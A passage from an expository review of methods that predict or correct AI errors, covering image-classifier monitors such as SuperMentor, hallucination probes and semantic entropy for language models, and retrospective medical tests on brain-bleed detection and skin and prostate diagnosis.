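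On ImageNet, SuperMentor's 70.4% beat Steep Slope Loss (66.7%), plain confidence (65.1% at its best cutoff), TrustScore (61.6%) and ConfidNet (59.3%). Grouping the nine test sets by type gives a different picture:

| ImageNet test images | Plain confidence, cutoff 0.7 | Steep Slope Loss | SuperMentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.5% | 68.6% | 73.3% |
| Corrupted (average of four) | 73.2% | 68.4% | 69.0% |
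| Deliberately altered (average of four) | 56.1% | 64.8% | 71.6% |

Plain confidence was better on ordinary images and on every kind of corruption. SuperMentor's overall lead comes entirely from the altered images, which make up four of the nine sets. If altered images carried less than about a fifth of the weight, plain confidence would come out ahead. (The nine scores that Han and Zhang print for plain confidence in fact average 66.1%, so the overall lead is also slightly smaller than reported.)

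SuperMentor has an advantage on altered images because the alterations are designed to make the mentee wrong, and often make it confidently wrong. When the mentee was a ViT, predicting errors from its confidence alone scored only 39% on one set of altered images, which is worse than guessing. A monitor that does not depend on the mentee's confidence is therefore useful when someone is trying to fool the classifier. But these alterations targeted only the mentee, and an attacker who knew about the mentor could try to fool both.

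The choice of cutoff also affects the comparison. For the ViT mentee, raising the cutoff from 0.7 to 0.9 lowered the average score of plain confidence from 63.1% to 50.5%. Han and Zhang tried three fixed values, but a hospital would tune the cutoff on its own cases. AUROC would have made the comparison fairer.

If errors were rare, most flags would be false alarms even at 70% accuracy on both right and wrong outputs, as the earlier precision calculation showed.

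### Hard images or one model's weaknesses

Han and Zhang also took 324 mentors trained on either the ResNet50 or the ViT mentee and tested each on the other. Most scored about as well as they had on their original mentee. A hospital could therefore keep its monitor after replacing the base model. However, a mentor may be learning which images are hard for any classifier, and little about the particular model it monitors.

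Han and Zhang's counts for ordinary ImageNet images support that reading. Both mentees misclassified the same 2,225 test images. ResNet50 alone misclassified another 1,352 and ViT alone another 561, so ResNet50 misclassified 80% of the images that ViT did. A mentor trained on ResNet50 and tested on ViT predicted 78.7% of the shared errors and 76.5% of the errors that only ViT made. ResNet50 had labelled the images in the second group correctly, so the same predictions would have been false alarms for ResNet50.

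The counts are also relevant to the objection that one should improve the model instead. Replacing the ResNet50 mentee with the ViT mentee would have corrected 1,352 errors and introduced 561. SuperMentor is itself a ViT, so anyone who has enough compute to run it beside a ResNet50 could use a ViT as the classifier. The relevant comparison for a buyer is therefore between SuperMentor and a better base model that uses its own confidence as the monitor.

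Han and Zhang claim that a mentor's vulnerabilities do not overlap with the mentee's, because the mentor works independently of the mentee's architecture and training. They compare the two networks using attention maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence a network's output. Different maps are weak evidence for this claim, since blur can make both networks fail even when they rely on different parts of a photograph. Networks can also rely on the same part and classify the image differently. Supporting the claim would require counting how often both networks fail on the same images.

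The mentor's design also limits its independence from the mentee. The mentor learns to imitate the mentee's scores, and its main network starts from weights trained on ImageNet, the same dataset the ImageNet mentee learned from.

### The colorectal tissue test

The study's only medical data are about 100,000 images of colorectal tissue in nine classes. SuperMentor averaged 81.8% across the nine kinds of test image, ahead of ConfidNet at 76.5%. On this dataset, it also led on ordinary images, scoring 88.5%, compared with 85.3% for Steep Slope Loss and 72.5% for plain confidence.

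The mentor's lead over plain confidence is probably overstated. Plain confidence scored 53.0%, 62.8% and 72.5% on ordinary tissue images at cutoffs of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and Han and Zhang did not try a higher cutoff, which might have raised the score further. The mentor's lead over the other learned monitors does not have this problem, and it is the study's best evidence that a trained mentor can help on unaltered images.

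SuperMentor lost its lead under two of the corruptions. With added noise, it scored 64.1%, while a measure based on the spread of the mentee's probabilities scored 79.5%. With oversaturated colours, SuperMentor scored 56.9%, not far above guessing. Colour is a practical concern in pathology because laboratories stain and scan tissue differently.

Han and Zhang used no financial or driving data and, as noted earlier, tried no corrections.

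### What the benchmarks found

Before the mentor study, plain confidence had already proved hard to beat. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) compared methods from four research fields that had rarely been tested against each other. The datasets included wildlife photographs, tissue slides and street numbers, and the tests included corrupted images, unfamiliar subtypes and entirely new classes. None of the published methods beat the softmax baseline across this range. Detectors of unfamiliar inputs did best when the new images were nothing like the training data, but lost that advantage when the changes were subtler.

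The error rate among accepted outputs, averaged over every possible threshold, was 14.3% with ConfidNet and 6.2% with plain confidence for wildlife photographs. ConfidNet did better on tissue slides, with 0.5% against 1.0% for plain confidence, and slightly better on slides that differed from the training data, with 13.2% against 14.3%. Results on the slides varied a lot between training runs, but they agree with the colorectal test. Learned monitors may suit tissue images better than everyday photographs.

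The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. On CIFAR-100, ConfidNet had a higher AUROC than Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a classifier many times with random parts switched off and averages the results. But Monte Carlo dropout left fewer errors among the accepted outputs (6.7% against 7.3%) because training with dropout made the classifier more accurate, and AUROC does not measure that improvement.

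Jaeger and colleagues also found a rounding error that makes plain confidence look worse than it is. When a classifier's top probability is very close to 1, it can round to exactly 1, so answers with slightly different confidence get the same score. For a ViT on CIFAR-10, storing the scores with 64-bit instead of 32-bit precision raised the AUROC of plain confidence from 0.86 to 0.95. A new method can therefore appear to beat this baseline only because the baseline's scores were rounded.

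*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) similarly found that no advanced method consistently beat plain confidence across datasets covering several types of medical scan. The paper still describes error detection as useful because the AUROC was above 0.75 on every dataset, well above chance.

*A Canary in the Neural Mine*, the most extensive recent comparison, tested 19 existing scores on corrupted images, artistic renderings and unusually difficult photographs. TrustScore matched or beat plain confidence on AUROC in only 17 of 385 combinations of network and test condition. Methods that measure distance in a network's internal features were especially unpredictable. One scored 0.81 with one network and 0.42, worse than chance, with another.

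The paper's own method, CANARY, improved only slightly on plain confidence. Average AUROC rose from 0.854 to 0.855 for a ViT and from 0.832 to 0.841 for the weakest network. Its main advantage is that it rarely did worse than plain confidence, which it matched or beat in 379 of the 385 combinations and trailed by at most 0.0002 in the other six.

None of these benchmarks included a large mentor trained on altered images, so their results do not directly contradict Han and Zhang's. The results agree with Han and Zhang's own ImageNet figures for ordinary and corrupted images.

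### Why extra signals add so little

*A Canary in the Neural Mine* explains why distances in feature space often add little to the confidence score. Training pushes the classes far apart in feature space, and the softmax probability already reflects how clearly an image falls into one class, so the distance to that class mostly repeats the same information.

CANARY therefore removes the main directions in which the features vary and measures how far the remainder lies from the remainders of training images in the predicted class. It converts this distance and the classifier's confidence into percentiles and combines their logarithms, with confidence receiving 70% to 95% of the weight. The method gains most where confidence is unreliable, but it cannot detect an error when the image looks entirely typical of the wrong class.

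Adding a redundant signal can even make error prediction worse. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) combined confidence, the spread of the class probabilities and a simple feature distance in a small model trained on 1,000 images, of which the classifier had misclassified 76. Adding the distance lowered AUROC from 0.924 to 0.881. With a further 1,000 images to set a threshold that guaranteed at most 5% errors, the system could accept 85% of outputs using the spread of probabilities alone, but 81% using all three signals. With 250 images, no threshold for the combination met the guarantee. These results come from a single training run on CIFAR-10 with a deliberately basic distance measure, so a better measure might still help.

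Another popular signal is consistency: rotate, blur or brighten the image slightly and see whether the label changes. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, prove a limit on what this can reveal. Let the margin γ be the gap between the classifier's two highest raw scores, and let Δ be the change in all the scores when the image changes. The label can flip only if

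γ ≤ √2 ‖Δ‖,

where ‖Δ‖ is the overall size of the change. If "cat" scores 5.0 and "dog" 4.8, a total change of about 0.14 can be enough to flip the label. If "dog" scores 2.0, the change must be at least 2.1. A flip is therefore largely a sign that the margin was small, which the original scores already showed.

Consistency could still help if wrong answers shifted more than right answers with the same margin, but on ordinary images they hardly did. Among images with similar margins, the size of the shift predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.515. For unmodified convolutional networks, consistency scored 0.057 below plain confidence and needed 8 to 15 times the computation.

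The result reversed for deliberately altered images, as it did for SuperMentor. Consistency separated altered images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.83, against 0.37 for plain confidence, though this task was to detect the alteration, not the classifier's error. Consistency also helped with noisy images, but a combination trained on noise did not carry over to other kinds of corruption. An attacker who accounted for the consistency check could evade it, but far fewer of those attacks fooled the classifier.

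For ordinary use, this evidence favours starting with the base model's confidence score, computed precisely and with a tuned threshold. A separate monitor is easier to justify where attacks are likely, or where a test on local data shows that it catches errors the confidence score misses.

### Who benefits from abstention

Average results can hide large differences between groups of people or images. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) examined classifiers that abstain when their confidence is low. Across five image and text datasets, abstaining raised average accuracy but often widened the accuracy gap between groups. For some groups, accuracy on the remaining cases fell as the classifier abstained more.

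A classifier can be confidently wrong when it relies on a misleading clue. One of the datasets shows waterbirds and landbirds against water or land backgrounds, with most birds in their usual surroundings. A classifier trained on it can learn to judge by the background, and will then confidently misclassify a waterbird on land.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 images show birds in their usual surroundings and 100 do not:

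| | Usual surroundings | Unusual surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Confident answers | 784 of 800 right | 25 of 50 right |
| Unsure answers | 60 of 100 right | 35 of 50 right |
| Accuracy if the system answers everything | 94% | 60% |
| Accuracy if it abstains when unsure | 98% | 50% |

Abstaining raises overall accuracy from 90% to 95%, but makes the answers for the smaller group less reliable and widens the accuracy gap between the groups from 34 to 48 percentage points. The system abstains on half of the smaller group and a ninth of the larger one. Whether the smaller group ends up worse off overall depends on who handles those cases. A careful expert might correct most of them, but nobody would review the 25 confident mistakes.

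As a partial remedy, Jones and colleagues trained classifiers to reach similar accuracy in every group before any abstention. Abstaining then improved accuracy for all groups. This method requires knowing during training which groups matter. A hospital that buys a finished product cannot retrain it this way, but it can measure missed errors and abstentions separately for each patient group.

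## Experiments on language models

An image classifier picks one label from a fixed list, so each output is either right or wrong. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its reply can be right in some places and wrong in others. For example, an answer about a heart drug might give the correct dose but cite a clinical trial that never took place. An error predictor for text should ideally locate the mistake, because a flag on the whole answer would not show a doctor which part to distrust.

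A model can also look unsure because it splits its probability between two correct wordings, such as "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction". This matters less in an exam with one right answer, where confidence scores predict correctness much better than they do on long answers. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* reports that on medical licensing questions, the probability of the chosen answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.87 for GPT-4o and 0.82 for GPT-4.

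Text also has an advantage. A monitor can check each token as it appears and stop the model before anyone reads the mistake.

### Reading a model's activations

As a language model processes text, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier trained on these numbers. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built probes that detect invented names, dates and citations while the model is writing.

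They had each model write long answers on subjects such as court cases, famous people and biology. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each name, date or citation and labelled it as supported or unsupported. The probe learned to predict this label from the hidden state h of each token:

p = σ(w·h + b),

where training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ converts the result into a probability. An entity's score is the highest score of any token in it, because only the last digits of an invented date may be wrong. The model computes h anyway, so the probe adds almost no delay. A stronger version also trains small additions to the model's weights, called LoRA adapters.

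The table gives AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B. Perplexity measures how improbable the model's own words were, and semantic entropy measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning.

| | Short trivia answers | Long general answers | Long medical answers | Maths solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Probe | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
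| Probe with LoRA adapters | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.88 |

The best probe detected 71% of the invented entities in medical answers, at a threshold that also flagged 10% of the genuine ones. That false-alarm rate is a serious problem in long replies. A reply with 20 genuine entities would have two false alarms on average, and only 12% of such replies would have none if false alarms occurred independently. A human checker agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels, so some apparent false alarms may be real errors.

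Obeso and colleagues also tested a system that replaced the model's answer to a short factual question with an abstention as soon as any token passed the threshold. Without the monitor, Llama 3.3 70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Abstaining made the remaining answers more accurate, but reducing errors meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers, which the researchers consider impractical. Their probes also do not target false relations between real entities, such as a recommendation of a real drug for a disease it does not treat.

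A hospital cannot access the hidden states of a closed model. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) instead run a second, open model (the observer) on the source passages, the question and the finished answer. They average the observer's hidden states over the answer and train a probe to predict whether the answer contains anything the passages do not support. They tested 2,700 answers from six models, and 35% of the answers had unsupported content. AUROC was 0.88 to 0.89, depending on the observer, and the smallest observer took 60 milliseconds per answer. Leaving one model's answers out of training lowered AUROC by only about 0.02.

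Rare errors were harder to catch. Two of the six models gave faulty answers only about 10% of the time. The probe's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, fell from 0.76 to 0.40 on their answers at the same threshold.

Length and arithmetic make errors harder to detect in answers about financial documents. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) reports that detection on PHANTOM, a benchmark built from company filings, gets worse as the excerpts get longer, though training a small model on similar data improves it substantially. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) points out that errors in answers to numerical financial questions often arise over several steps of calculation, so there may be no single invented figure to find.

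Studies disagree on how well activation-based detectors carry over to new subjects. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained detectors on individual neurons in five small models. AUROC averaged 0.78 within a subject (0.81 for finance) but 0.56 when they tested a detector on one of the other five subjects. In *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models* (2026), probes trained on trivia lost only 5 to 16 percentage points on two other sets of general questions. Obeso and colleagues' probes did as well on unseen medical prompts as on general ones.

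The likely explanation is that Vaddi and Vaddi changed the task as well as the subject. Their detectors were trained on trivia and tested on classifying the sentiment of financial phrases or finding security flaws in code. Obeso and colleagues' probes still had to detect invented entities in long answers, and their training data already covered many subjects. When the probes were trained only on short answers, their AUROC on long answers was about 0.10 lower than when they were trained on long ones. A bank should therefore test a probe on the kind of document and question it will handle.

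### Measuring disagreement in meaning

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to the same question vary in meaning. The user asks the question several times and groups the answers that imply each other. If a share Pᵢ of the answers falls in group i, the entropy is −Σ Pᵢ log Pᵢ. The method requires no training and no access to hidden states.

*Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy* (Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on 706 questions about medical images. The researchers asked GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 each question 15 times. With base-10 logarithms, the score is 0 if all 15 answers agree and 1.18 if all differ. The stricter of their two filters rejected questions scoring above 0.3. That still allows a lot of disagreement, because a question that gets one answer nine times and another six times scores 0.29.

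GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 51.7% on all the questions to 76.3% on the 334 that passed the filter. These figures imply that the filter removed 262 of 341 wrong answers (77%) and 110 of 365 correct ones (30%). For GPT-4.1, the paper reports a rise from 54.8% to 63.8%, but its separate results for the two datasets imply a rise to 68.3%.

Much of the gain came from dropping a difficult type of question. In the larger dataset, GPT-4o identified the type of scan correctly 82% of the time but the abnormality only 14% of the time. The filter kept 114 of 125 questions about the type of scan and 11 of 125 about abnormalities. Accuracy in this dataset rose from 59% to 79%, but the change in the mix of questions would have raised it to about 73% even if accuracy on each type had stayed the same. GPT-4o answered 4 of the 11 remaining abnormality questions correctly. GPT-4.1's accuracy on abnormality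 questions fell from 12.8% to 9.7% after filtering. Radiologists usually know the type of scan already and would most want help with abnormalities, where the filter helped least.

The method also misses errors that a model makes consistently. On one question, all 15 of GPT-4o's answers had the same meaning, but its answer, "Noncontrast MRI", was wrong. *Confidently Wrong* cites an argument that uncertainty-based methods in general miss most errors made with high certainty.

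Repeated answers also take a lot of computation, since 15 answers form 105 pairs to compare. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) reaches the same performance with 41% fewer answers on average. Text that already exists can't be checked this way directly, so for finished clinical summaries, *Reverse Probing* (2026) had a model explain each sentence ten times and measured how much the explanations varied.

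Semantic entropy needs no training data, so unlike a probe, it isn't tied to a particular subject. Its accuracy still depends on the task, falling from 0.81 on trivia to 0.60 on long medical answers. *Calibrated?* (2026) cites two studies that found it the most consistently calibrated method for clinical questions. The paper also reports that mentioning a patient's sexual orientation or religion distorts models' accuracy and confidence, so a hospital would need to check its threshold separately for different groups of patients.

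### Predicting success from the question

The assessors described earlier take only the question as input, so a system can use them to send a risky question straight to a person or a stronger model. However, they make the same prediction for every answer, so they cannot distinguish a model's correct answers from its wrong answers to the same question.

Some questions lack the detail needed for a safe answer. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) trains a probe to detect ambiguous medical questions from a model's hidden states. The probe achieved near-perfect AUROC, even on datasets unlike its training data, while semantic entropy was often close to chance. Detecting ambiguity is different from predicting errors, since a model can also answer a clear question wrongly, but when the probe flags a question, the system can ask for the missing detail. The probe's threshold may carry over to new datasets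 less well than its ranking of questions, because for one model the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies of ambiguity ranged from 5 to 25 percentage points across datasets.

### Correcting the output during writing

Zou, Ban and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Copilot*, skip the flag and adjust the output directly. While they fine-tune a language model, the Pilot, they keep a log of its mistakes. For each token, the log records the input, the Pilot's hidden states and the error, which is the correct probabilities minus the Pilot's. A second model, the Copilot, learns to predict this error. In use, the system adds the prediction f to the Pilot's probabilities p̂:

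p̃ = p̂ + λf,

where λ sets the strength of the correction and is usually 1. Suppose the Pilot gives "10" a probability of 60% and "9" a probability of 40%, and the Copilot predicts errors of −0.3 and +0.3. The adjusted probabilities are 30% and 70%, so the system writes "9". In one of the paper's examples, the Copilot makes this same change in a word problem about fairground tickets.

The paper's headline improvement of 34.5% is the relative gain of the smallest model, whose average accuracy on arithmetic rose from 11.3% to 15.2%. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 65.9% to 67.8% with a small Copilot, and Qwen2.5 7B improved from 78.1% to 81.7% with a larger one. The Qwen2.5 7B pair scored slightly higher than Qwen2.5 14B, which reached 80.8% and has more parameters than the pair combined. Adding a Copilot can therefore be a better use of computing power than using a bigger model.

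Zou and colleagues prove that a small enough correction reduces the expected squared error of the Pilot's probabilities, provided the Copilot's own error stays below a limit. This guarantee covers only the average error, and the Copilot adjusts every token, including correct ones, so it can still make a correct answer wrong. A gain of two percentage points could mean that it fixed two answers in a hundred and spoiled none, or that it fixed ten and spoiled eight. In medicine, these outcomes could cause very different amounts of harm, as the skin-lesion corrections showed.

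The tests covered common sense, arithmetic, and product and music recommendations, but included no medical or financial questions. A Copilot worked about equally well with a separately trained Pilot of the same type. However, the log contains only mistakes on the fine-tuning data, and the researchers warn that narrow data could limit what the Copilot learns to correct.

### Reusing past mistakes in medical coding

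Medical coders translate hospital notes into standard codes for diagnoses and procedures, which affect how much the hospital earns. *LearnActCoder* (Ghaffari, Sen and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5 for this task in two roles, a Coder that proposes codes and a Judge that removes poorly supported ones. The system first codes 25 notes with known answers and turns its 1,028 mistakes into short written lessons. It then adds lessons about missed codes to the Coder's prompt and lessons about wrongly added codes to the Judge's, without changing the model's weights.

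The researchers then tested the system on 150 new notes, with and without the lessons. With the lessons, the average F1 for procedure codes rose from 11.5% to 17.4%. Results improved on 65 notes, got worse on 24 and stayed the same on 61. For diagnosis codes, F1 rose from 41.1% to 42.6%, with 76 notes better and 66 worse, but the increase was not statistically significant. Giving the system raw examples of the same mistakes raised F1 for procedure codes only to 12.1%, so the benefit seems to depend on turning mistakes into general lessons.

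On 250 notes from another dataset, the lessons made the system more cautious. The share of its proposed diagnosis codes that matched the billing record rose from 36.1% to 40.3%, but the share of recorded codes that it found fell from 48.0% to 44.8%. F1 did not change significantly. Some of the remaining errors may be impossible to fix from a single note, because billing records can include information recorded elsewhere. GPT-5 attributed about a quarter of the original mistakes to information missing from the note.

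### Unprompted self-checks

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and sometimes interrupt it with a phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?" Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, studied these interruptions in four open models solving maths problems. They focused on checks made without a visible contradiction or failed calculation to prompt them. With GPT-5 as grader, an average of only 24.4% of these checks came when the solution had gone wrong. The figure ranged from 15.8% to 37.3%, and larger models did no better.

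Kim and colleagues argue that such imprecise checks are still useful because many errors leave no visible sign. In these cases, each step follows plausibly from the last, so a model that reacts only to contradictions never goes back to check its work. Models without reasoning training corrected themselves in under 1% of responses, mostly after an obvious error.

To test this argument, the researchers cut off failed solutions partway through, inserted a short expression of doubt and let the model continue. About 15% then reached the right answer, with no hint about where the mistake was. When the researchers cut solutions off 90% of the way through and let the model continue without the phrase, almost none reached the right answer. They also fine-tuned models on 800 of the models' own correct solutions, none of which contained any expression of doubt. The strongest model's score on a competition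 maths exam fell from 80.0% to 43.3%.

The insertion test used only failed solutions, so it could not measure how often needless doubt spoils a correct one. That rate affects whether a check is worthwhile. In the earlier formula, with L = 100, c = 1, d = 5 and a repair rate of 15%, the action threshold is 6/20, or 30%, so a check with 24% precision is not worth making. If needless checks do no harm (d = 0), the threshold falls to 1/15, or about 7%, and the same check is clearly worthwhile. The drop in exam scores suggests that the checks helped overall in these models, at least in mathematics.

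### Language models as judges of other models

The simplest way to use another model as a monitor is to ask it whether an answer is wrong. When Rathmayr and colleagues asked their four observers this, the AUROCs were 0.42 to 0.73, compared with 0.88 to 0.89 from the same models' hidden states. The smallest observer almost never said that anything was unsupported. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) found a similar gap in clinical models. Their hidden states indicated how strong the evidence for a medical claim was, but the grades they gave when asked were uninformative. Larger judges may do better, since the four observers were fairly small models from 2024 and larger Qwen models judged better than smaller ones.

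Judging its own work seems to be even harder for a model. Kim and colleagues cite several studies in which language models corrected errors that someone else supplied but failed to fix the same errors in their own output. In *LearnActCoder*, GPT-5 judged codes that GPT-5 had proposed. Without the lessons, F1 for diagnosis codes was 39.8% with the Judge and 41.1% for a single call to the Coder, which was not a significant difference. The Judge was supposed to remove unsupported codes, but a smaller share of codes matched the record with it (36.1%) than without it (44.8%). The two roles may have shared mistakes, but the exchange between them may also have introduced new ones.

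Trained probes show less sign of a blind spot for their own model's errors. When Obeso and colleagues tested each model's probe on text by four other models, its AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its score on the model's own text. But each probe was trained on its own model's text, which may have hidden some weakness there. Probes on larger models scored higher on every model's text, and all probes scored lower on text by larger models. A small judge is therefore likely to be least accurate on a large model's output.

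Choosing a judge from a different model family does not guarantee independence either. In *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, models from different families gave identical wrong answers to the hardest questions. Gorbett and colleagues similarly found that pairing models from different families barely changed how many false claims both models accepted.

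## Tests on past medical cases

In a retrospective test, researchers run a monitor on stored scans or records from patients whose diagnoses are already known. They can measure how well the monitor predicts the AI's errors on clinical images and compare the AI's answers with the decisions doctors made at the time. But those doctors never saw the monitor's warnings, so researchers can only make assumptions about whether a warning would have changed a doctor's decision or improved the patient's outcome.

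The recorded diagnosis may also be incomplete. A woman whose mammogram looked normal ten years ago probably had no biopsy, so her records include a cancer in that image only if someone found it later.

### Five networks beside a brain-bleed detector

The brain-bleed detector in the Stanford test has clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but it is a closed product. It outputs only "bleed" or "no bleed" and marks suspicious slices of the scan. Hospitals get no confidence score to set a cutoff on, so they can't use the simple baseline that did so well on image classifiers. Fang and colleagues used the votes of the five networks instead. They gave the networks different designs, trained them on 18,370 public head scans and tested them on the 2,919 scans from their own hospital.

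Splitting the earlier counts by the detector's output shows where its errors lie:

| | Output "bleed" | Output "no bleed" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector right, all five networks agree | 632 | 847 | 1,479 |
| Detector right, at least one disagrees | 151 | 697 | 848 |
| Detector wrong, at least one disagrees | 39 | 415 | 454 |
| Detector wrong, all five agree | 21 | 117 | 138 |

The detector found 783 of the 1,315 bleeds (60%) and wrongly reported a bleed on 60 of the 1,604 clear scans. All the networks agreed with the detector on 138 of its 592 errors, or about 23%.

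To find out what drives agreement, the researchers labelled 281 scans in detail and applied Shapley analysis, which divides the credit for a prediction among its inputs. On scans with a bleed, the volume of blood mattered most, and agreement was higher for larger bleeds. On scans without a bleed, features that resemble blood, such as calcification or a tumour, reduced agreement. The 138 unanimous errors fit this pattern. Fang and colleagues warn that full agreement on a wrong answer could give a radiologist false confidence.

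"No bleed" outputs were still less likely to be wrong when all five networks agreed. In the test, 12% of the unanimous "no bleed" outputs were wrong, compared with 26% of all "no bleed" outputs. If only 5% of scans showed a bleed, about 1% of the same networks' unanimous "no bleed" outputs would be wrong.

Nobody outside the manufacturer knows whether the commercial detector was trained on the same public scans as the networks, which could have led them to make the same errors. The researchers avoided this overlap with a second, open-source detector by retraining it on half of the public scans and keeping the other half for the networks. The balance between gains and false alarms was similar.

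### How rare bleeds change the balance

The monitor sorts outputs by whether a radiologist should have increased, similar or decreased confidence in the detector. A "bleed" output falls into the decreased-confidence group if no more than two of the five networks agree with it, and a "no bleed" output only if none agree.

Fang and colleagues resampled their test scans to imitate settings where 30%, 15% or 5% of scans show a bleed. They then compared the relative gain in accuracy with the false-alarm rate, assuming that radiologists correct every flagged error. For "bleed" outputs, accuracy rose by 4.7%, 11% and 38% as bleeds became rarer, while false alarms fell from 0.89% to 0.45% and 0.14%. For "no bleed" outputs, the gains shrank from 3.4% to 1.4% and 0.41%, while false alarms rose from 1.1% to 1.3% and 1.4%. By this comparison, flags on "bleed" outputs are worthwhile at all three rates,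 but flags on "no bleed" outputs are clearly worthwhile only at 30%.

These percentages are hard to compare because they have different denominators. The gains are relative to the detector's accuracy on one kind of output, whereas the false-alarm rates match the paper's counts only as shares of all scans. Converting both to approximate numbers per 10,000 scans gives a clearer picture:

| Scans with a bleed | "Bleed" outputs: errors flagged | "Bleed" outputs: false alarms | "No bleed" outputs: errors flagged | "No bleed" outputs: false alarms |
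|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 85 | 90 | 230 | 110 |
| 15% | 100 | 45 | 115 | 130 |
| 5% | 115 | 15 | 40 | 140 |

The two kinds of output move in opposite directions because their error rates do. When only 5% of scans show a bleed, more than half of the detector's "bleed" outputs are wrong, so a flag on one is usually correct. Only about 2% of its "no bleed" outputs are wrong, so most flags on those are false alarms.

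Even so, about one in five of those flags marks a missed bleed. That is above both action thresholds in the earlier worked example (7% and 17%), although the figures behind those thresholds were only illustrative. In a 2026 policy brief, Fang and colleagues write that false alarms on negative outputs often outweigh the improvements when bleeds are rare. A hospital could reasonably disagree if it considers a missed bleed much worse than an unnecessary second look.

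A bigger weakness is that the strict cutoffs catch few errors. The paper's percentages imply that these cutoffs flag about a third of the wrong "bleed" outputs and a fifth of the missed bleeds. At a 5% bleed rate, the detector would miss about 200 bleeds in 10,000 scans, and the flags would catch about 40 of them. Looser cutoffs would catch more of the missed bleeds but raise many more false alarms.

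The researchers also measured the gains against the detector working alone, but a radiologist normally reads the scan too. A flag prevents an error only if the radiologist would otherwise have accepted the detector's wrong answer, and no one can tell from stored scans how often that happens. The researchers also appear to have chosen the cutoffs using the same scans they used to measure the gains, which would make the results look somewhat better than on new scans.

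Hospitals need to know the bleed rate in each department before they choose cutoffs. Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions* reports that flags on negative outputs bring a net gain at the bleed rate typical of emergency departments. But in the paper's own count of 8,935 recent scans, bleeds appeared in 35% of inpatient scans, 9% of outpatient scans and 6.5% of emergency scans. By that count, these flags would be most useful for inpatients.

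The policy brief adds that performance differed by gender, age and race, probably because the training data underrepresented some groups or differed from the test data. Each new use requires its own labelled scans to train the five networks. In the bleed test, four or five networks were enough, and the benefit of more training data levelled off at roughly 5,000 to 10,000 scans.

When a detector reports its confidence, a hospital can get some benefit without extra networks. In *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm*, the 73 additional reviews described earlier reduced missed bleeds from 19 to 16.

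### Switching the diagnosis automatically

Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates went a step further and changed the output, which few retrospective tests do. Their pipeline, described earlier, uses an error detector and then an error-type classifier to decide when to switch a diagnosis between benign and malignant. The table shows the severe errors, meaning confusions between those two categories:

| | Before correction | After correction |
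|---|---|---|
| Skin: benign labelled malignant | 153 | 75 |
| Skin: malignant labelled benign | 67 | 70 |
| Prostate: benign labelled malignant | 55 | 52 |
| Prostate: malignant labelled benign | 136 | 115 |

On the skin images, the correction removed 78 false cancer diagnoses but added three missed cancers, so it reduced total harm unless a missed cancer is more than 26 times as bad as a false cancer diagnosis. A difference of three images could easily be chance, so the result is best read as a large reduction in false cancer diagnoses and no improvement in missed cancers. On prostate tissue, almost all of the improvement came from fewer missed cancers.

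Both error detectors were weak. On skin, the reported precision (0.67) and F1 score (0.49) imply that the detector found about 39% of the base model's errors (roughly 120 of 314) and raised about 60 false alarms. On prostate tissue, the detector found only about 64 of 670 errors, with a similar number of false alarms. The detectors learned only from the base model's outputs on its own training images, and a shortage of mistakes in those outputs may partly explain the weak results.

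A weak detector can still be useful if a more accurate check comes before the system switches a diagnosis. The prostate error-type classifier was right 92% of the time about whether an error confused benign and malignant tissue. However, it had trained only on real errors, so it had not learned to leave correct outputs unchanged, and about half of the outputs it received from the detector were correct. The net benefit was small. Among 2,122 tissue images, severe errors fell by 24, while correct diagnoses rose by 16 and confusions between grades of cancer rose by eight.

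The comparison with plain confidence doesn't show which signal is better. In the skin test, flagging every output with below-average confidence found about 72% of errors at a precision of 0.45. The trained detector found fewer errors and raised fewer false alarms, but a stricter confidence cutoff would probably also have reduced false alarms. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates argue that high precision matters most here because each false alarm could spoil a correct diagnosis.

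The paper also reports results for a simpler alternative, a network of the same type trained only to separate benign from malignant skin lesions, which was 89.4% accurate. The seven-diagnosis model was 85.5% accurate on that distinction before correction and 90.4% after it, so the pipeline classified about 15 more of the 1,512 images correctly than the simpler network did. Training a model only on the distinction that matters most therefore gave most of the improvement. The pipeline's practical advantages are that it keeps the seven diagnoses and leaves an existing model unchanged.

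### Redrawing an organ's outline

Some medical AI draws an outline instead of naming a disease. A segmentation model marks which parts of a scan belong to an organ or tumour, and doctors use the result to plan radiotherapy or measure the heart. An outline is rarely just right or wrong, so its quality needs a score. The usual one is the Dice coefficient,
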